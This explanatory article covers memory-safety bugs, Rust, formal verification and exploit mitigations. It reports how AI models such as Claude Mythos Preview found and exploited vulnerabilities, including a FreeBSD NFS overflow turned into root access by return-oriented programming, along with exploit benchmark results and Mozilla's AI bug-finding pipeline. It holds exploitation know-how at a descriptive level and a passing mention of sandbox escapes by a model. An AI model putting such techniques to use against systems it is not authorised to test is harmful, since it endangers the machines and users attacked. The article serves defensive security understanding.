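# Memory-safe languages and formal verification as defences against AI attackers

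## Memory errors, safe languages and proofs: the basic ideas

A program is memory-safe when every read and write touches only memory that the program has set aside for that purpose and has not yet given back. C and C++, in which most operating systems, web browsers and network software are written, do not guarantee this. A memory-safety bug is an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not. An exploit is an input or program that uses a bug to do something an attacker wants, such as running the attacker's own code on the victim's machine. AI now lets attackers find such bugs and write exploits for them faster, as CIO Dive reported from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

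Programmers can fix these bugs one at a time or try to write software in which the bugs cannot occur. A memory-safe language has rules and checks that prevent memory-safety bugs, except in code explicitly marked as exempt. Formal verification goes further and uses a mathematical proof, with each step checked by a computer, to show that a piece of code meets a written statement of what it must do. Looking at how a small C program goes wrong helps show what each method achieves.

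### How a C program uses memory

To a running program, memory is one long row of bytes, each with a numbered address. A C program keeps most of its changing data in two regions, the stack and the heap. The stack holds the working data of function calls. Each call adds a frame containing the function's local variables and a return address, the place in the code where execution should resume afterwards. When the function returns, its frame is no longer valid and the next call reuses the space. The heap holds data that has to outlive a single call. The program allocates a heap block of a given size with `malloc` and releases it with `free` when the programmer chooses.

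A pointer is a variable that holds an address. In C, it doesn't record how large the object at that address is or whether the object still exists. The programmer has to keep track of both and can make mistakes with either. The survey *Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014) divides memory errors into two corresponding kinds. An out-of-bounds error uses a pointer that points outside its object, as when a program asks for item 11 of a list of ten. A use-after-free error uses a pointer to an object whose memory the program has already freed.

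A use-after-free error occurs when a program uses a pointer to memory it has already freed. After `free`, the allocator may give the same block to the next part of the program that asks for memory. Suppose that part fills the block with text from the network while an old pointer still treats the block as the original object. C++ objects often contain the address of a table of functions to call. The program now reads that address from the attacker's text, so the attacker controls where its next call through the old pointer goes. Szekeres and colleagues point out that this works even if the faulty code only reads memory.

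Either error often has no visible effect. The C and C++ standards leave the result undefined, so the program may crash, continue with corrupted data, or behave differently under another compiler. Miller (2020) counted Microsoft vulnerabilities by type over more than a decade and found that out-of-bounds access on the heap and use after free were the two most common. The next most common were type confusion, in which code treats one kind of object as another, and the use of memory that the program never initialised.

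### One function in C and in Rust

The following C function handles a message whose first byte gives the length of the text after it. The parameter `len` is the number of bytes that really arrived.

```c
void handle(const uint8_t *msg, size_t len) {
    uint8_t buf[64];
    size_t n = msg[0];          // length, as stated by the sender
    memcpy(buf, msg + 1, n);    // copy n bytes into buf
    process(buf, n);
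}
```

The first byte can hold any number up to 255, but `buf` has room for only 64 bytes, and the code never checks the number against that limit. If an attacker puts 200 in the first byte and attaches 200 bytes of text, `memcpy` fills `buf` and writes the remaining 136 bytes over whatever is next to it in memory. On common processors that includes the return address, so when `handle` finishes, the processor jumps to an address the attacker supplied.

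The function also never compares `n` with `len`. If a sender states a length of 60 but attaches only two bytes, the function copies 58 bytes of unrelated memory into `buf`. If `process` then sends the text back, the attacker can read those bytes. Heartbleed, the 2014 bug in the OpenSSL encryption library, was a leak of this kind. An attacker may also overwrite an ordinary variable instead of the return address. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of `isAdmin`, a true-or-false value that determines whether a user may perform privileged operations.

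Adding `if (len < 1) return;` before the first read and `if (n > sizeof buf || n > len - 1) return;` before the copy repairs the function. These checks are easy to write, but a large C program contains many thousands of places that need such checks, and the check that protects one of them may be in another file that somebody later edits.

Here is the same function in Rust, a language that Mozilla originally developed for the kind of work C does:

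```rust
fn handle(msg: &[u8]) {
    let mut buf = [0u8; 64];
    let n = msg[0] as usize;
    buf[..n].copy_from_slice(&msg[1..1 + n]);
    process(&buf[..n]);
}
```

This version repeats the programmer's mistake, and the compiler accepts it. But the type `&[u8]` is a slice, a pointer that carries the length of its data, and the compiler adds a bounds check wherever the code picks out part of a slice or array. When `n` is 200, `buf[..n]` fails its check and the program panics, stopping the current task before any bytes are copied. The attacker gains no control of the machine but could still halt the server with one message, so a careful Rust programmer would test the length and return an error.

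What would a proof about `handle` have to establish? The specification, the precise statement of what the code must do or never do, might read as follows, for every possible message:

- Every read from the message falls between `msg[0]` and `msg[len-1]`, and every write to the buffer falls between `buf[0]` and `buf[63]`.
- If `len` ≥ 1, `n` ≤ 64 and `n` ≤ `len` − 1, then `handle` calls `process` with exactly `n` bytes, where `buf[i]` = `msg[i+1]` for each `i` from 0 to `n` − 1.
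- In every other case `handle` returns without calling `process`.

The original C function breaks the rule about reads and writes. The Rust version follows that rule but panics on a malformed message, when the specification requires it to return. The repaired C function meets the whole specification. Memory safety alone is a weak requirement, since a function that discarded every message would be memory-safe.

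### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

Advocates of safer languages often say that memory errors make up 70 percent of serious vulnerabilities. The number comes from Microsoft and Google's Chrome team, which counted different things.

Each year, about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed and entered in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue were memory-safety issues, according to the company's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019). The figure includes vulnerabilities of every severity and draws on the work of Microsoft's security response centre, which had triaged every reported vulnerability in the company's products since 2004. The data covered 2006 to 2018, according to *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners abroad.

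*Memory safety*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, reports an analysis of 912 serious bugs, meaning those of high or critical severity, since 2015, all in the version of the browser that ordinary users run. Around 70 percent were memory-safety problems, and half of those were use-after-free bugs. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) dates the finding to 2020.

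Both counts cover large products written mainly in C and C++, and both include only bugs that somebody found and reported, which are not necessarily the ones attackers use. People often quote the figure without these limits. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025), for example, attributes an estimated 70 percent of software vulnerabilities in general to memory errors, which neither count supports.

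Newer figures are lower. Memory errors had fallen from 70 percent of Microsoft's vulnerabilities in 2016 to 50 percent, according to a June 2025 guide by CISA and the National Security Agency, as summarised in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* The most recent count comes from *SoK*, a study of browser security by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026). They collected 4,099 vulnerability reports for Chrome and Firefox from 2016 to 2025 and classed 2,233 of them, about 54 percent, as memory corruption. A language model assigned the labels, and one of the researchers checked a random 100 and agreed with them all. The new count includes Firefox as well as Chrome and describes no cut-off for severity, so it does not prove that Chrome has improved since 2020. For big C and C++ codebases, the evidence supports little more than a range of half to 70 percent, depending on what is counted.

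### How languages prevent memory errors

*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) lists three sources of memory safety in Java, Python and Go: run-time bounds checks, garbage collection and the absence of raw pointer arithmetic. The bounds checks work like those in the Rust function above. A garbage collector is a part of the running program that identifies objects the program can no longer reach and frees only those. The programmer never calls `free`, so no pointer in use can refer to a freed object. Without pointer arithmetic, code cannot add a number to an address and read whatever is stored there.

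Garbage collection uses memory and processor time, and it can interrupt a program at inconvenient moments. Microsoft (2019) noted in a companion article that operating-system kernels and network stacks cannot tolerate this overhead or these interruptions. This is a large part of why they are still written in C and C++.

Rust needs no garbage collector because the compiler determines when to free memory. Its first rule, ownership, is that every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the compiler inserts code to free the value. Assigning a heap object to another variable moves ownership to that variable, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old name, so two parts of a program cannot both free the same block.

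Code often needs to look at a value without taking it over, and for this Rust has borrowing. A reference borrows a value under two conditions, which a part of the compiler known as the borrow checker enforces. No reference may outlive the value it refers to. And at any moment a value may have either any number of read-only references or a single reference that permits changes, never both. The compiler refuses this program:

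```rust
let msg = vec![3, 10, 20, 30];
let first = &msg[0];      // borrow the first element
drop(msg);                // error: msg is still borrowed
println!("{}", first);
```

The equivalent C compiles, frees the block and then reads it. The condition about changes prevents a less obvious error. A growable array that runs out of room moves to a larger block and frees the old one, so adding an element while other code holds a reference to an existing element could leave that reference pointing at freed memory. Rust rejects the addition while the reference is still in use.

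Rust still does most bounds checks at run time, but the borrow checker works at compile time and adds no run-time overhead. Its rules do make some programs harder to write. Structures whose parts point at one another, such as doubly linked lists, fit the ownership rule badly, and C programmers often have to rethink a design before it will compile. Dan Wallach, who managed a programme for translating C into Rust at the US defence research agency, acknowledges in DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024) that the rules "can feel constraining". They also have a benefit beyond memory safety. In Miller's comparison of Rust with C#, a garbage-collected language from Microsoft, both prevent out-of-bounds access and use after free, but only Rust also prevents two threads from changing the same memory at once.

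No such rule catches a logic bug, which is code that does the wrong thing without corrupting memory. In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) mentions an administrator's page that doesn't check whether the visitor is an administrator, a mistake a programmer can make in any language.

### Unsafe code

The Rust compiler cannot check some necessary operations. A device driver has to write to a fixed address assigned to the hardware. A memory allocator has to turn raw bytes into objects. A Rust program that calls a C library depends on the library to use the pointers it receives correctly. Rust has the keyword `unsafe` for these cases. Inside an unsafe block, the programmer may follow a raw pointer, call functions that the compiler cannot confirm are safe, and do a few other things that ordinary Rust forbids. The borrow checker still examines ordinary references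 there, but the programmer is now responsible for memory safety.

Programmers usually wrap a small amount of unsafe code in a function that other code can call safely. Rust's growable array, for example, handles raw memory internally, and its users never see a raw pointer. This narrows the search for memory errors, since the vast majority of them, Kobzol writes, require the `unsafe` keyword somewhere. But code without a single unsafe block still depends on the unsafe code beneath it, and *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that such code has had errors.

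### Mitigations for existing C code

Szekeres and colleagues thought it unrealistic to rewrite the billions of lines of C and C++ then in use. Most of the Chrome codebase is still C++, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Code like this relies on mitigations, which leave a bug in place but make it harder to exploit. Three mitigations are standard on desktop computers, phones and servers.

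A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places between a function's local variables and its return address. The function checks this value before it returns and so detects any overflow that has changed it. An attacker who has learned the value, or who can write to the return address directly, can avoid detection.

Non-executable memory is a processor feature that prevents code from running in memory regions meant for data, including code an attacker has hidden in a message. Attackers get around this with return-oriented programming, in which they chain together short fragments of the program's own code to do what they want.

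Address randomisation places the stack, the heap and the program's code at different addresses each time the program runs, so an attacker who overwrites a return address does not know where to point it. A second bug that leaks a single address can defeat this protection.

These measures have little effect on speed. Szekeres and colleagues put the slowdown from canaries at typically under 1 percent and that from address randomisation at under 10 percent on average. The measures are also stronger together, because an attacker facing all three usually needs an information leak as well as a bug that lets them write to memory. But each works by withholding some fact or tool that a patient attacker can often recover.

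Browsers also run risky code in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process must find another bug to get out. Like the sandbox, more targeted mitigations leave the programming errors in place, but they can still help a good deal. Chrome's MiraclePtr prevents a freed block of memory from being reused while any protected pointer still refers to it, which makes a use-after-free bug on that block harmless. Zheng and colleagues counted 112 memory-corruption reports in Chrome's user-interface code in 2022, and 47, 22 and 7 in the next three years. They attribute the fall to MiraclePtr.

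### Fuzzing and AddressSanitizer

Before capable AI models arrived, fuzzing was the main automatic way to find memory errors in C programs. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. Some fuzzers build each input from a grammar, such as the rules of HTML. Others start from sample files and change them at random, usually tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. These fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and change it further, so over millions of runs their inputs reach deeper into the program.

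A memory error does not always cause a crash, however. If a message makes `handle` write 65 bytes into its 64-byte buffer, the extra byte may land in unused space and the program may keep running normally. AddressSanitizer, a tool built into the main C and C++ compilers, detects such errors by checking each read and write against a table of the bytes the program may currently use. It surrounds every object with a forbidden zone and delays the reuse of freed blocks. The 65th byte falls in a forbidden zone, so the program stops at once and prints the line at fault. Programs run at roughly half their normal speed under AddressSanitizer, so developers use it for testing and seldom in released software. It can also miss a stray access that skips the forbidden zone and lands in another valid object.

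A more basic limit of both tools is that they can find errors only on inputs somebody has run. There are about 10<sup>156</sup> different messages of 65 bytes, so no tester will try them all, and in practice fuzzers leave whole regions of a program untested. Zheng and colleagues traced 485 memory-corruption reports to the code through which web pages reach browser features such as graphics and audio. Chrome's own fuzzers had run 17 percent of the lines in its code that handles these features.

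### What a formal proof consists of

A proof can cover all the messages at once because it uses an arbitrary `n` instead of particular values. It has four parts.

Formal verification starts from a model of the code, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. Memory, for example, can be modelled as a function *M* from addresses to bytes. If the source and destination don't overlap, memory after `memcpy(d, s, n)` is a new function *M′*, where *M′*(*d* + *i*) = *M*(*s* + *i*) for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, and *M′* agrees with *M* everywhere else. The specification, such as the one for `handle` above, then states what must be true of the model.

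The proof is the chain of steps from one to the other. To prove the write is safe, someone must show that `n` ≤ 64 when the copy runs. In the original function, the only available fact is that `n` came from a single byte. This gives `n` ≤ 255, which does not imply `n` ≤ 64, so the proof fails at the line with the bug. In the repaired function, execution reaches the copy only if the check has passed, so `n` ≤ 64 holds and the proof succeeds.

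The last part is the checker, usually a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. It verifies that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by accepted rules of logic. A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether human or machine.

Other things do need to be trusted. The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For `handle`, it includes the checker and the model, which must match what C really does. It also includes the compiler, which could turn correct source code into incorrect instructions, and the processor that runs them. The proof also depends on the caller passing the true length of the message as `len`. Finally, the trusted computing base includes the specification, because the proof shows that the code meets it, but only people can judge whether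 it describes what they wanted. The specification above does not restrict who may send messages, so a proof that `handle` meets it does not protect against a forged message.

Ordinary Rust code also has a trusted computing base, consisting of the compiler, the hardware and all the unsafe code and C libraries that the program uses. Rust's guarantee is narrower than that of a full proof, but it comes with every successful compilation, whereas a proof has traditionally taken experts a great deal of work. In August 2026 David Weston, Microsoft's vice-president for AI security, recommended using memory-safe languages in general and formal verification for the most critical boundaries in the code. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026), Weston said that Microsoft had used AI agents for such verification and had found a potentially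 catastrophic flaw before release, in code that had passed all its tests and review by human experts.

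## FreeBSD's file server: how an AI model turned a buffer overflow into full control

FreeBSD is an open-source operating system, written largely in C, that many companies run on their servers. It can share files over a network using the NFS (Network File System) protocol. Its NFS server runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so anyone who takes it over controls the whole machine.

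In March 2026 FreeBSD's developers fixed a bug in this server, CVE-2026-4747, that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. In its security advisory, FreeBSD (2026) credited the find to Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic, "using Claude", the company's AI model. Twelve days later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found the bug and written a working exploit for it, with no human help after the first prompt. Anthropic at first gave the model only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix important software before similar models became common.

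The researchers put the software and its source code in a container, a closed-off environment without internet access, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, guessed what might go wrong and ran the software to test the guess. A final copy judged whether the reported bugs were real and important. For FreeBSD, the researchers also asked for exploits so that they could report the most serious bugs first. The model produced the exploit after working through hundreds of files over several hours.

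### The overflow

The bug was in code that checked a signature on each incoming request. The code copied part of the request into a 128-byte buffer on the stack. The copy started 32 bytes into the buffer, after some fixed header fields, which left 96 bytes of room. The code limited the length of the incoming data to 400 bytes instead of 96, so a sender could write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. The example function `handle` has almost the same flaw, but it has no length check at all, which is probably easier to notice than a check with the wrong limit.

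FreeBSD's advisory is inconsistent about who could attack. Its description of the problem allows for a client that has not logged in, but its section on impact mentions an "authenticated user". FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026), the developers' note on the fix, describes an attack by an unauthenticated user. So do Carlini and colleagues, whose exploit needed no account. However, they describe the target as any machine running NFS, which is too broad. According to the advisory, only kernels that had loaded a particular module for the Kerberos login system were vulnerable.

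### From the overflow to the whole machine

The first 104 of the 304 extra bytes fell on other data, and the remaining 200 covered the function's return address and the memory after it, so an attacker could control what the kernel executed next. Mythos Preview got around non-executable memory with return-oriented programming, which chains together fragments of the kernel's own code. The chain added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in as root, the administrator account with unlimited rights. It took up more than 1,000 bytes, five times the space available, so the model split the work across six requests. The first five stored data in unused kernel memory, and the sixth used it.

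Two standard mitigations that would have made this much harder were absent. FreeBSD compiled its kernel with an option that adds stack canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters. This buffer was an array of 32-bit integers, so the compiler added no canary. FreeBSD also does not randomise its kernel's load address, so the locations of the code fragments were predictable.

The server also rejects requests that lack an identifier matching a client it knows. To construct one, an outsider needs two facts about the machine, and guessing them could take up to 2<sup>32</sup> attempts, about four billion. Mythos Preview found that servers that also support a newer version of NFS disclose nearly all of this information to anyone who asks.

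Carlini and colleagues admit that from the source code alone they might have dismissed the bug as unexploitable because of canaries. Only an attempted exploit showed that this function had none. An independent security company had already exploited the same bug with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but people had to guide it.

A bounds check stops the attack before any of these defences matter. FreeBSD fixed the bug by adding a run-time test that the data fits in the buffer, so the server now treats an overlong request as invalid. Rust would have inserted an equivalent check, as it does in `handle`, regardless of the array's type or the compiler's canary settings. When a Rust check fails, the program panics, which in a kernel can halt the whole machine, but an attacker gains far less from crashing a file server than from logging in as root.

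### What Mythos Preview could and could not exploit

Anthropic also gave different models the same tests. In one, the models tried to exploit bugs in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 had found these bugs, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, and in 29 further attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of running its own code.

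The details of the test make the jump look smaller. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin that is hostile to Anthropic's claims, takes them from the technical document that the company issued with the model. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 181 of 250 runs, or 72.4 percent, with five runs for each of 50 categories of crash. Most of those successes came from a few bugs that it could exploit very reliably. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the same document, leaving out the two easiest bugs cuts full code execution to 4.4 percent, although Mythos Preview still made at least partial progress in 85.2 percent of runs. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox and other layers of defence, so the 181 successes are far from equivalent to 181 attacks on Firefox users.

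A broader test used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. The researchers graded the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program executes next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in only one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all in fully patched software. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but that may not matter to an attacker who can afford many runs.

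A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP labels the bytes it sends with 32-bit numbers that wrap round to zero. OpenBSD compared two of these numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which works only when they are less than 2<sup>31</sup> apart. A missing check let an attacker supply a number so far away that it came out both below a lower value and above a higher one. The programmers had reason to think this was impossible, and when it happened the kernel wrote through a null pointer and crashed. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could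 have known in advance which run that would be.

The researchers also tested Mythos Preview on known bugs, giving it a list of 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. One exploit, which combined several bugs to give an ordinary user root access, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. For a few of these bugs the model referred to published exploit walkthroughs, so the result is weaker evidence about new bugs than the FreeBSD case is.

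In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found a number of bugs that let an attacker write outside an object's bounds. Many could be triggered over the network, but the model did not turn any of them into a working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues credit to the kernel's layered defences. It did write nearly a dozen working exploits for an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine, by chaining two to four vulnerabilities. It also found a memory bug in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language but could not produce a working exploit for it.

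The model also found logic bugs, including errors in encryption libraries that could let an attacker forge certificates, and flaws in web applications that could let an attacker log in without a password.

### Later tests and later models

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results on two new benchmarks designed mainly by academic researchers. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself.

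ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests AI models on 41 repaired bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable build and the patch that fixes the bug, so it does not have to find the bug itself. Software then checks which of 16 capabilities the model has achieved, up to running arbitrary code, and replays the more advanced exploits under different memory layouts so that a memorised address won't work. The defences stay on, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists them as address randomisation, stack canaries and V8's own sandbox, which confines a bug in the engine to the memory where a web page's objects live.

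Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs, counting runs with and without automatic prompts to use its whole budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 capabilities with the prompts and 9.55 without them, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and 4.30. Full code execution here gives control of only one browser tab, and an attacker would still have to escape the browser's process sandbox.

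ExploitGym is larger and easier for the attacker. It has 898 fixed bugs from OSS-Fuzz projects, V8 and the Linux kernel, and its standard test turns mitigations off. Within two hours per bug, Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code through the intended bug in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Counting successes through other bugs in the same software raises the totals to 226 and 36. The benchmark's makers estimated for Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that 60 to 70 percent of the bugs are exploitable, so Mythos Preview's 157 would be 25 to 29 percent of those.

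Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview three times. In June 2026 it released Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, alongside Fable 5, the same model with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at attacking software. Epoch AI lists it at 36.7 percent on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end simulated attacks, against 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. Its success rate on the Firefox test was 88.4 percent, according to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, while Fable 5 scored zero because its safeguards block such work. The 88.4 percent may include partial successes, so it can't safely be compared with the earlier 72.4 percent.

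Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's own cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5.2 came out in November and is better still at finding vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. It also costs less than its predecessor, at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations must apply for access to the Mythos version, while anyone can use Fable 5.2, so it is mainly safeguards and vetting that keep these abilities from the public. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

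### Friction and hard barriers

Some mitigations protect a program mainly by making attacks tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect these to become considerably weaker, because language models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They think mitigations that impose hard barriers, such as non-executable memory and the randomisation of kernel addresses, will remain important.

The examples don't fit the distinction very well. The FreeBSD exploit used return-oriented programming to get round non-executable memory. On Linux, Mythos Preview overcame address randomisation by using a second bug to read an address, and it also found a place where the kernel reveals one deliberately. These defences make the attacker find another bug or leak. That is more than friction, because an attacker who lacks the second bug cannot make up for it with patience. But the barrier is weaker than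 it was when finding a second bug took an expert weeks.

The failed remote attacks on Linux are the best evidence that barriers still work. The model failed even though it had plenty of bugs to work with. An outsider cannot run programs on the target, so they have fewer ways to learn a memory address than a local user. But the result does not show which of the kernel's defences stopped the attacks, and it dates from April, before the three later models.

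V8's sandbox held for a shorter time. Opus 4.6 could build useful attack tools inside it but could not reliably escape. Mythos Preview escaped in more than half of the test environments, and Cheng and colleagues describe it as the only model that could do so reliably. Bugcrowd reports that GPT-5.5, which was already public, got past the sandbox for around half of the vulnerabilities.

It seems more useful to judge each mitigation by what else an attacker needs once it is in place, and how much effort that now takes to find. A bounds check on every memory access prevents the overflow that the attack starts from, no matter how many times the attacker tries. Hardware such as CHERI aims to give existing C code the same protection.

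### Finding a bug and exploiting it

Sceptics have focused on the first half of Anthropic's claim, that finding the bug took a model like Mythos Preview. One is Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities and therefore an interest in the answer. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight small or cheap models the vulnerable FreeBSD function and some context about where its data came from. All eight spotted the overflow, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Another, DeepSeek R1, counted two header fields that the published arithmetic omits. That leaves 88 bytes of room in the buffer and makes the overflow 312 bytes, which Fort thinks is correct.

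This was a much easier task than Anthropic's, since Fort had already picked out the function. When he gave six of the models the repaired function, three still reported a vulnerability in all three runs, and only GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was right every time. On the subtler OpenBSD bug, GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of eight models to work out the whole chain of errors.

Fort answered the first objection with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. AISLE wrote a simple scanner that sends every file of a program to a cheap model, then has the model review its own findings several times. The table shows how many of three runs were correct for each of the three models tested in both experiments. On repaired code, a correct answer means not reporting the bug.

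| Model | Function alone, with bug | Function alone, repaired | Whole file, with bug | Whole file, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With the scanner, the smallest model stopped raising false alarms about the repaired code, but both of the smaller models missed the real bug at least once. AISLE then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. The team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and reported several real bugs, one of which the maintainer of FreeBSD's NFS code confirmed and began fixing. In June AISLE announced three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities, found after Anthropic finished its own scan.

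All of the scanning and testing for *System Over Model* cost under $100 in model fees. This isn't comparable to Anthropic's $20,000, because AISLE's figure leaves out the work of the people who sorted the findings, and its scanner never runs the code to check whether a bug is real. An independent rerun, *System Over Model, Tested*, shows why the sorting matters. It used two open models on about 50 files. The first attempt seemed to miss the FreeBSD bug and a second found it, but the scanner reported it among many false positives.

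None of AISLE's small models wrote a working exploit. When Fort told them which mitigations were missing, they correctly explained why the bug was exploitable, and several suggested ways to fit an attack into the small space. None proposed spreading it over several requests, and Fort did not test their suggestions. The models had no tools for running code, and he believes such tools would narrow the gap.

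Epoch AI's review of the public evidence also separates finding bugs from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI had no comparable test of bug-finding that was still hard enough. After Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with the same funding.

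Results from curl, a widely used library for transferring data, support the doubters. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code, and Mythos Preview added one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives. Epoch AI nevertheless says the model raises fewer false alarms than its predecessors and is better at judging which bugs are serious, and attributes this partly to its skill at writing exploits. A working exploit proves that the bug is real, so a maintainer can start fixing it without first having to verify the report.

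## Firefox: finding and fixing bugs in place with AI

Defenders can search code with AI models too, and they have some advantages over attackers. They know the program, they can search new code before releasing it, and when they fix a bug, the update removes it for everyone who installs it. The case for keeping old C and C++ code, instead of rewriting it in a memory-safe language, rests on these advantages. A search can start at once and leaves working code alone, while a rewrite can take years, during which the old version still needs patches. A search also finds logic bugs, which no memory-safe language prevents.

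Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, has used AI on a large scale to find and fix bugs in its existing code. Its engineer Bobby Holley argued for this approach in April 2026 in *The zero-days are numbered*, a post that Nick R.J. quotes. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. Automatic tools used to miss many bugs that a skilled person could find, which favoured attackers because they could spend months of expensive work on a single bug. Holley wrote that Mozilla had found no kind of bug that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. If that is right, defenders can now find those bugs cheaply too, and attackers lose a long-held advantage.

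### Mozilla's pipeline

Mozilla first experimented with having models such as GPT-4 read risky code without running it, but this raised too many false alarms to be practical. In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla a set of real bugs. After fixing them, Mozilla built its own bug-finding system on top of its fuzzing machines, as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains.

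Engineers choose which files and functions to search, using their own judgement and automated signals. Each file goes to a separate temporary virtual machine, where an AI agent is essentially told only that this part of the code contains a bug and that it should find the bug and build a test case. The agent writes and runs a test, then revises its theory of the bug if the test triggers no fault. The system discards any suspected bug that the agent cannot reproduce, which is the main improvement on the early experiments.

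Firefox displays web pages in sandboxed processes, while a parent process with more privileges runs the rest of the browser. When the agent searches for sandbox escapes, it may change Firefox's own code, provided the changed code runs only inside a sandboxed process. This imitates an attacker who has already taken over that process with another bug. Fuzzers rarely find escapes of this kind.

The next step is to compare each finding with known bugs and remove duplicates. Engineers then rate the severity of the remaining bugs. A bug is rated high if an attacker could trigger it through normal browsing, and moderate if the victim would also have to do something unusual and complicated. Mozilla's engineers assume that any use-after-free or out-of-bounds access that AddressSanitizer reports could be exploitable. They generally don't write exploits to check, whereas Anthropic did for FreeBSD, and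 they spend the time they save on finding and fixing more bugs. People write, review and test each patch and manage its release. More than 100 people contributed code to this effort in the spring of 2026.

One of the bugs was 20 years old. Firefox's code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, kept a pointer to a table entry that other code could cause to move. This is the same use-after-free error that Rust prevents in growable arrays. A very short web page triggered another bug by adding more than 65,535 rows to an HTML table, which overflowed a 16-bit number. Fuzzers had missed that bug for years.

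### Fixes per month

Mozilla shipped 258 security fixes in 2025, between 17 and 31 a month, according to figures Willison reproduces from Mozilla's chart. The monthly count rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

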